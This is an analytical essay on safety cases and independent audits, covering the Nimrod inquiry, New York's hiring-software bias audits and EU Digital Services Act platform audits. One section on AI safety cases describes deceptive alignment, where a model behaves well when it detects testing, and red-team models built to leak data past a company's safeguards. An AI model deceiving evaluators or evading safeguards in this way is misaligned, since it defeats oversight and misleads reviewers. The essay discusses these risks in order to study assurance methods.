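Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he described safety cases that consultants had padded to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor". Some had never visited the type of aircraft they were writing about. The consultants gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted.

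He made the same complaint about audits of safety cases, that they looked at the process and ignored the substance. Years earlier, a former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inspector was describing what Power calls the control of control.

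Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* reports that he named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, but omits his support for keeping them. He recommended that the ministry write its safety cases itself, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, and keep one concise case and one risk register for each type of aircraft. He wanted the cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

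He also wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case" and define it as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. This would make it harder to leave 40% of the hazards open, because whoever wrote the case would have to show how each risk is managed, rather than just find enough evidence that the aircraft is safe.

The Military Aviation Authority still uses the old name, and still defines a safety case as a compelling argument that a system "is safe" for a given use. When it audited safety cases in the years after the review, it found that too often they were collections of evidence with nothing connecting the evidence to a claim. Identifying the problem and publishing a remedy had evidently not been enough to solve the problem, even in the organisation that lost the aircraft.

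### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the task of writing a safety case. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to make such an argument will notice evidence that supports it and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case are an obvious example, because they began by assuming the aircraft was "safe anyway".

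Leveson argued the point again in 2014 in *NYTimes*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list that took its title from a newspaper article. She wrote that reviewers have the same confirmation bias as authors, and that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge each argument individually. She preferred prescriptive rules that draw on past experience. Engineers following a set process do not choose what to show the regulator, so she concluded that such a process is not subject to this bias.

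Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) replied in *Safety Cases* from the University of York, where much of the modern method originated. They accepted that confirmation bias was a credible worry, but rejected the idea that engineers always finish the design before writing a safety case. Researchers at York and elsewhere had long urged engineers to develop the two together, so that they could still change the design if the argument was weak.

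They were equally critical of the evidence on their own side. They found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety, and most of it relied on interviews, literature reviews and anecdotes from big projects. They added that most other safety methods have the same problem because their effects are hard to measure. Producing a safety case might help engineers understand their system better, but it also costs money that could go to other safety work.

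Accident rates do not settle the dispute either. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, and Britain required safety cases for it because of a disaster. The danger may explain the safety cases, so a fair test would compare similar platforms with and without them.

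Leveson's alternative works best where engineers already know the hazards and the precautions. A rule that every compartment with fuel and a hot duct must have fire suppression might have saved XV230. But a set process only helps if people follow it, and the Nimrod project team did not follow its own safety management plan. Someone also has to interpret the results. And a new technology may have no past accidents on which to base the rules.

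There was some common ground in the *NYTimes* thread. One participant, summing up the disagreement, suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review by people whose job is to find flaws. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also requires the people writing a safety case to look for reasons why the system may be unsafe. Adversarial review seems the best available answer to Leveson, although it depends on finding reviewers who are competent and willing to be unpopular.

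### What AI developers borrowed

Early proposals for AI safety cases concentrated on the arguments a developer could make. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would not try to cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers judge the model safe.

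The British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, helped turn the first option into a template. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Arthur Goemans and colleagues started from ways criminals might use a model for cyberattacks, derived test tasks from them, and used the model's results as evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. The argument is easy to follow, but a poor result means little if the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The argument also no longer holds once a new model can do the tasks.

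In 2025, researchers moved on to models that might be capable of harm. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, describes a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. The developer's red team, a group that plays the attacker, builds models designed to leak data past the company's safeguards. The developer then has to argue that these models' attacks were strong enough and that the safeguards will work as well in real use.

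In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues asked how sure anyone should be of a claim such as "this model does not pose unacceptable risk". They found it difficult to quantify their confidence in an argument about cyberattacks, but trying helped them improve the argument. The exercise was more useful than the figure, much as with the formula for audit risk.

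*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is more critical, finding that safety cases for the most capable AI models depart from many basic methods of safety engineering and that this limits their effectiveness. Its worked example starts with two hazardous events and builds the safety argument and risk assessment around them. One is a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. Starting from what could go wrong is close to what Haddon-Cave meant by a Risk Case.

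### Which failures could recur

The Nimrod failure most likely to recur in AI is a safety case that describes a different system from the one in use. The Nimrod safety case was wrong about when crews used the duct. An AI developer can create the same kind of error in an afternoon by giving a model new tools, or changing the software that monitors it, after the tests are over.

AI developers could also make the "safe anyway" assumption, by arguing that earlier models did no great harm. This inference is weaker for AI than it was for the Nimrod, because the aircraft stayed much the same for years, while a new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. A developer with a release date has the same temptation as the Nimrod project team to call an open hazard tolerable.

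Other causes were specific to military contracting. BAE, the project team and QinetiQ could each assume that one of the others had done the thinking. The ministry was cutting costs while keeping old aircraft in service, and XV230 was probably still flying only because its replacement was late. An AI company that writes its own safety case, as Anthropic does in its risk report, avoids the handover between contractor and customer and meets Haddon-Cave's demand for home-grown cases. But the company has more to gain from a favourable conclusion than the RAF had, and the ministry could at least have rejected BAE's work, though it failed to do so.

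AI adds a difficulty that the Nimrod did not have. Anyone who opened the aircraft's compartment could have seen that it contained no fire suppression. A deceptively aligned model, however, might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, so the evidence could mislead even a reviewer who reads every page. Korbak and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing the safeguards against models that the red team has built to misbehave. The reviewer must still judge whether the red team was as resourceful as the real model would be.

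## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city chose this outside check rather than a safety case. Researchers have since counted and read the audits, and a state auditor has examined how the city enforces the law.

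### What employers must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score or recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reads this phrase narrowly. According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

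Two employers can therefore buy the same software and only one will need an audit. The law does not cover an employer that gives the software's score and an interviewer's score equal weight, and applicants cannot tell how an employer weighs the two scores.

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines the audit as an impartial evaluation that tests, at a minimum, for disparate impact, meaning a lower success rate for one group, whether or not anybody intended it. The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women with Asian men. The law does not require auditors to look at age or disability. DCWP's final rule (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

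The employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the jobs section of its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use a tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer has to agree only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. The paper adds that the law doesn't make clear whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

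### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Selected | 60 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 45% |
| Impact ratio | 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67 | 1.00 |

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. To reach 0.8 here, the tool would have had to select 72 people from group A, 12 more than it did.

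Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the bias audit. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.67, or even 0.10, complies once it has published the figure and sent the required notices, and it can go on using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits. In *Local Law 144* (2023), they argued that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if half of 200 men and half of 200 women score above the median, the ratio between the two rates is 1.00, meaning they are equal. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 32 of them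 are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview. The published audit would not show this ratio of 0.25.

### Few employers published an audit

To learn what a job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

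Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and not published it. Some may have posted the audit somewhere obscure or sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many needed an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

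Applicants who found one of the 13 distinct reports would not have got enough explanation from it to help them decide whether to apply. The law does not even require employers to explain that a lower ratio is worse.

### What the audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. But some auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on sale violated the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law left employers room to pick favourable figures.

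These recollections cannot show how often employers hide bad results, but the motive is clear. A rejected applicant or a federal agency can use a ratio of 0.67 on a company's own website as evidence in court, and a lawyer may reasonably advise that a city fine is the smaller danger. This is what Power means by managing secondary risk. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool, but it did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

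A larger study suggests that many employers do publish unflattering figures. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that employers and software vendors had published by early November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This could be consistent with the earlier study, because one report can contain dozens of ratios. The nine low ratios that Wright and colleagues found could have come from as many as nine of their 13 reports.

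The larger study also shows that some of the audits were rituals of verification in Power's sense, because they could not have detected bias. When an employer has too little real data, the law lets the auditor use "test data", and 16% of the reports did. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so a badly biased tool would have got the same result as a fair one.

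Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may rely on an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and these audits probably relied partly on the same calculations. Each employer can set its own cut-off score, so a pooled result may be a poor guide to any one employer's results.

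A more common problem, found in 83% of the audits, is that the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants, all from group A, did not state their race. If the tool rejected all 50, group A's selection rate would be 60 out of 250, or 24%, and its impact ratio would be 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 44% and the ratio 0.98. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

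The law has no pass mark, but one auditor announced that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. The firm was awarding its own grade, which comes close to audit-washing.

The city's rules leave much of the audit method to the auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an auditor must decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors have done more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who carry out these audits, adds checks on governance and risk assessment because a purely mathematical test misses some of the ways tools do harm. These checks could expose causes that a ratio cannot,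 but they could also lead auditors back to the paperwork that worried Power, so they are best done in addition to the ratio test.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of enforcement. According to the summary in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the report's main conclusion was that DCWP had not designed or implemented an effective system.

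DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

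DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had published the results. These are only potential violations, and one company may account for several of them, so 17 out of 32 is not a violation rate. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP's review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not catch any that had published nothing.

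Six months earlier, the department's head had given the City Council some of the reasons. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for this, and took an "education-first approach". The city's technology office was available to help, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it about possible violations.

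DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But null compliance makes such evidence very hard to see from outside, and DCWP had hardly looked for it. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement.

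The city's approach to enforcement began to change in 2026, though the audit requirement stayed the same. A new mayor appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The first cases under Levine, as described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), involved matters such as delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, but not hiring software. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

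### A ritual, or a law that is barely applied?

This record could mean that the audits are rituals and the city needs a better audit. It could also mean that the law is barely applied, so many employers that need an audit never get one or never publish it. In that case, the city needs investigators.

Weak enforcement and a loose definition probably explain most of the silence. The auditor examines whom the tool selects, not the employer's fairness policies, so the audit that the law describes is not a case of control of control. If the data are real and reasonably complete, a tool that strongly favours one group will show a low ratio, and about half the published audits contain a low ratio. Employers' behaviour also suggests that the audit does more than protect them from blame. An audit that did only that would be popular, but some employers have paid for one and then hidden the result.

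The ritual explanation fits both the audits built on random scores and what happens after a bad result. If DCWP fined every employer that lacked an audit, New Yorkers would see many more ratios, but an employer with a ratio of 0.67 could publish it and keep using the software. Better enforcement also wouldn't end the use of the median test or pooled data, because the rules allow both.

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also make a case for it. They think it is most likely to work by making employers stop to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law also seems to put some pressure on vendors, although it does not cover them. Most employers lease their software, so a vendor whose customers need audits has a reason to get its product tested. Within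 a month of the law taking effect, the researchers had found five audit reports from vendors and 14 from employers. A market for auditors has also developed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm built to automate the required tests.

It is harder to tell whether the law has made hiring fairer. An employer that gives up its software goes back to human reviewers, who may be more or less biased than the software, and the law does not require anyone to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

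Connecticut's legislature drew on New York's law in 2026 but left out the compulsory audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants and workers about the tools they use. Courts hearing discrimination claims may also consider whether an employer tested its tools for bias, which gives employers a legal reason to test voluntarily.

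## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an audit that a company can fail, unlike New York's bias audit, which has no pass mark. Every year the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with almost all their duties under the act, from handling reports of illegal content to protecting children. Some of these duties concern recommender systems, the machine-learning systems that choose what each user sees next. Two rounds of audit reports appeared in 2024 and 2025, and the European Commission, which supervises these companies, has since fined one of them, X (formerly Twitter). The fine makes it possible to compare an auditor's conclusions with the regulator's later findings.

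### How the yearly audit works

Article 37 of the act requires audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first round covered 19 of them, including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Wikipedia. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result. Daniel Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the company must give the auditor all relevant data and that the auditor must have the skill to audit algorithms.

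For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes where something falls short. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so overall opinions reveal very little. If a platform has 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on a duty, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion, has to explain why.

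Most of the auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) lists the methods that the standard takes from financial auditing: examining records, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning managers, seeking confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. The aim is "reasonable assurance". FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) of X followed different standards but had the same aim, which it defined as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". ISAE 3000 covers how to gather and weigh evidence, but it does not specify what would make a recommender system safe.

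The platform must then respond publicly to the recommendations, either acting on each one or justifying its refusal. X's *Audit Implementation Report*, its reply to FTI, includes examples of both. X repaired a faulty "Contact us" page and published it in seven languages. FTI also recommended that X enforce its rules consistently for all accounts, including those with large followings. X declined, arguing that "context matters", and wrote "Not applicable" where the form asked for alternative measures. A refusal brings no automatic penalty, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaching the duty behind the recommendation.

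### Results of the first two rounds

The accounting firm KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while the share that were positive with comments fell from 17% to 15% and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. In the second round, 19 of the 23 platforms still received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received a fully positive one. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

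KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, and its figures may overstate the improvement. The three shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion, known as a disclaimer. For example, auditors might judge 100 duties and find 11 breaches, then decline to judge five of those 11 the next year because the Commission has started to investigate. The negative share would drop from 11% to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, although no platform had changed anything. Disclaimers were already common in the first round, so this probably explains only part of the fall. Some of the improvement looks real, since negative conclusions on the duty to tell users why a platform has restricted their content, for instance, fell from 26% to 5%.

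Results have also both improved and worsened between rounds. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the highest share of them in the second. Audits that existed only to give comfort would be unlikely to produce such a reversal.

### Strict about notices, lenient about systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 deal with the largest dangers. They require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children's wellbeing. If Power is right, auditors will be strict where a check is easy and will avoid judging these risks. KPMG's figures for the second round make a rough test possible:

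| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks every year | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems and other factors affect those risks | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

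Auditors withheld a conclusion about equally often on all four duties, including systemic risk. Where they did reach a conclusion, 53% of platforms failed on notices and only 6% failed on assessing systemic risks. An auditor can judge a notice by checking whether the platform sent it and what it contained, but nobody has yet settled what makes a risk assessment good enough. The easiest check in Article 34 is whether a platform has kept its supporting documents, and 87% passed that without comment.

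John Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. He found that on these articles, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risk and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Only X received negative conclusions. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers.

Albert's best example is the duty to assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search advised those companies to write clearer policies on when this duty applies, but did not say that any particular feature should have had an assessment. Their advice fits Power's description of "control of control" almost exactly.

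The law partly encourages auditors to check a platform's procedures instead of its risks, because Article 34 requires platforms to assess their own risks and the auditor then checks that self-assessment. But the Commission's detailed rules also require auditors to analyse whether a platform's countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and auditors need evidence about the risks themselves to do that. Holznagel found that the accounting firm EY had inspected how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk, but saw no sign that EY had estimated any of the risks itself.

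Some auditors excluded the platforms' algorithms, the central subject of the audits. EY wrote in its YouTube report that it offered no assurance about how the platform designed, ran or monitored its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, but Holznagel says this is a reason to test them.

Auditors also let platforms define the act's vague terms. EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so Meta supplied the definitions. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Meta set the threshold for Facebook at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Similarly, the assessor in Google's privacy assessment measured the company against its own goals. The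 DSA reports do publish the definitions, so outsiders can object to them.

Loose criteria can make it hard for a platform to fail an audit of even a simple duty. Platforms must let influencers declare that a post is commercial. Taylor Annabell, in *DSA Audits*, compared how auditors checked this at eight social media services. All eight passed, including X, which had no labelling tool and expected users to add hashtags such as #ad. Asking managers how the system worked was the only step that every auditor took. Only Deloitte gave a sample size, which was one video. But EY noticed that YouTube's tool was missing from one of its mobile apps, and YouTube promised to add it.

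More evidence from the second round counts against Power. Zalando's auditors never considered the online shop's internal controls good enough to support an opinion, so they tested its compliance more directly. Another auditor failed a platform for its endless scrolling and time-limited offers, which users meet every day, so auditors can evidently judge a platform's design when they choose to.

### Why auditors hold back

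EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann had warned that such firms might crush more ambitious audit methods. All three firms belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition, which advised that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. The firms' dominance helped this cautious practice spread.

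The official reason is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the second audit of X, adds that an open investigation suggests a possible breach. BDO could not get documents explaining the Commission's reasons or benchmarks, so it felt unable to identify all the risks or design adequate tests.

Albert sees fear of liability as a second motive. If the Commission later contradicts an auditor's conclusion, the auditor may face a legal or professional challenge. In Power's terms, this is a secondary risk. BDO's wording is consistent with that fear, since BDO accepts responsibility for its opinions only to X, even though X has to publish the report.

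A disclaimer is more honest than an unfounded pass, and auditors of a new law do lack benchmarks. But Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip assessing a duty because a regulator is examining it. Access wasn't the problem at Facebook either, where EY reported that the company had cooperated fully. Accepting a disclaimer because a regulator might hold unseen evidence would also excuse too much, since that could be true of any duty at any time.

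The Commission presumably investigates where it suspects a breach, so an audit that skips the provisions under investigation leaves out the duties the platform is most likely to be breaching. This weakens the audit more than a few random gaps would. In its audit of Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions because they were under investigation, including those on children's safety and systemic risk.

### X changes its auditor

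The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 over several duties, including those on systemic risk. FTI started its audit of X the following March. It could not gather enough evidence to judge one of these duties, the prompt and fair handling of reports of illegal content, but it still reached conclusions on the others.

Some audits reached negative conclusions. FTI Consulting found that X's assessment of systemic risks was not rigorous enough and that X did not measure whether its countermeasures worked. According to Albert, X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce the assessment. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to consider the risks of leaving those posts up as well. Albert classes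 FTI's findings as procedural too, so even the strictest audit of the first round dealt largely with procedure and documentation.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the next audit.

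Of the 75 requirements BDO counted, it gave no conclusion on ten that the Commission was investigating, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. For another 14, X reported that nothing had happened during the year to trigger the duty, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. BDO gave positive conclusions on the remaining 51, some with comments. It reported no breaches, although the auditor X had replaced did find some. BDO called its overall opinion "negative" solely because of the ten requirements without a conclusion, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

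Albert thinks X picked an auditor that it could expect to withhold its opinions. The change could have a more innocent explanation, since the act does not require a company to keep its auditor and some other EU rules force companies to change theirs. But only two of the 19 platforms audited in both rounds changed auditors, and one was X, which had received the most critical audit. This is only one case, but other auditors will have noticed that FTI lost X as a client.

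On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. The fine did not concern systemic risk, which the Commission was still investigating. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), X had breached three other duties, and FTI had reached a conclusion on each of them:

| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users through the design of the service | Negative: X had no established process for spotting manipulative design | Breach: X's "verified" checkmarks deceived users |
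| Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements | Positive, with comments on some parts | Breach: the archive was hard to search and unreliable |
| Give researchers access to public data | Positive | Breach: X put unnecessary obstacles in their way |

FTI was right about one duty and wrong about two by the European Commission's standard. The archive is the most instructive case. The law requires it to have an application programming interface (API) so that researchers' software can query it automatically. FTI got an error message when it tried to use X's API, but still gave a positive conclusion with comments. The Commission wrote that this failed test alone pointed to a breach.

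Outsiders who tested X's advertisement archive learned more than its auditor, FTI, which had given the archive's contents a fully positive conclusion. A researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF collected advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France, took a random sample of 250, and found only 58% of them in the archive's search results. The Commission ran its own tests and found that X made users wait 200 seconds for search results that its system could deliver in 15.

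X cited its positive audit to protect itself from blame, but the Commission rejected this defence. It replied that audits exist to inform its supervision and that it need not accept them at face value. The Commission also quoted FTI's complaint in the audit that the archive's search results were "overly challenging for the average user". Part of the audit therefore helped the regulator, although the audit's formal conclusion was wrong.

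The case gives cautious auditors some support, because FTI reached a conclusion of the kind they were afraid to reach, and the regulator contradicted it. But FTI already had enough evidence, without the Commission's files, to see that the API had failed, and gave that evidence too little weight. Withholding a conclusion would not have corrected that mistake, and would have left out FTI's negative finding on deceptive design, which the Commission later agreed with.

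The Commission did not use the case to discourage disclaimers. In a footnote to its decision, it noted without criticism that BDO's report contains no conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert wrote in the same month that the Commission had not yet formally addressed the use of disclaimers.

### Testing platforms with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose a different kind of audit. They first read four audit reports from the first round, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They looked at advertising to children, advertising based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions, and users' control over recommendations, but not at systemic risk.

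Auditors checked the same duties in very different ways. The act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. In its reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY took this to refer to the age the user had stated. In its YouTube report, EY wrote that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the platform sorted minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures.

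EY checked recommendations by confirming that Facebook's users could access the controls and by comparing YouTube's results before and after a change of settings. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted such limits reached less favourable conclusions than those who made confident claims without published evidence. They had only the public versions of the reports, so the missing evidence may be in confidential annexes.

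Their alternative is to create automated accounts and record how the platform treats them. To test for profiling of children, auditors would set up some accounts for ages 14 to 17 and others for ages 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests in both groups, such as gaming, beauty and fitness. Each account would build a history by searching for and watching videos on its topic. It might then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, while the auditors counted the advertisements that matched its interests. If the younger accounts did not see significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adult accounts, the auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

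The main attraction of this test is that a platform with perfect paperwork could still fail it. However, the last step needs more work. A small experiment will often find no significant difference between children and adults, which could make a platform that obeys the law look guilty. A platform that showed children half as many targeted advertisements as adults might pass, although the act allows none when the platform knows their age.

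Comparing the children's accounts with each other would probably be better. If the platform shows different advertisements to the gaming accounts and the fitness accounts, it may be profiling them, or it may just be matching each advertisement to the video on the screen. A simulated 15-year-old's account with a declared age of 15 also cannot show what happens to real children who lie about their age.

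Solarova and colleagues also note that auditors would need separate software for each platform, that simulated users behave less naturally than people, and that earlier studies have proved hard to replicate. The method cannot check how a company governs itself, so they want it to supplement the existing audits. Direct testing is feasible, though. The Commission tested X's archive directly, and Holznagel notes that under an earlier German law on illegal content, testers sent large numbers of notices to platforms and watched how the platforms responded.

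### The third round

The third round covers 2025–2026 and has a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, expected the round to add the EU's code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. Auditors can also use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, under which a platform can no longer rely only on the age users state, as Facebook and Instagram did. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors could ask a platform that ignores them to explain why.

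This gives auditors a benchmark they lacked, but it may not help with the platforms that worry the Commission most. KPMG reports that in the second round of audits, auditors reached no conclusion on the general duty to protect minors at several social media platforms, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms.

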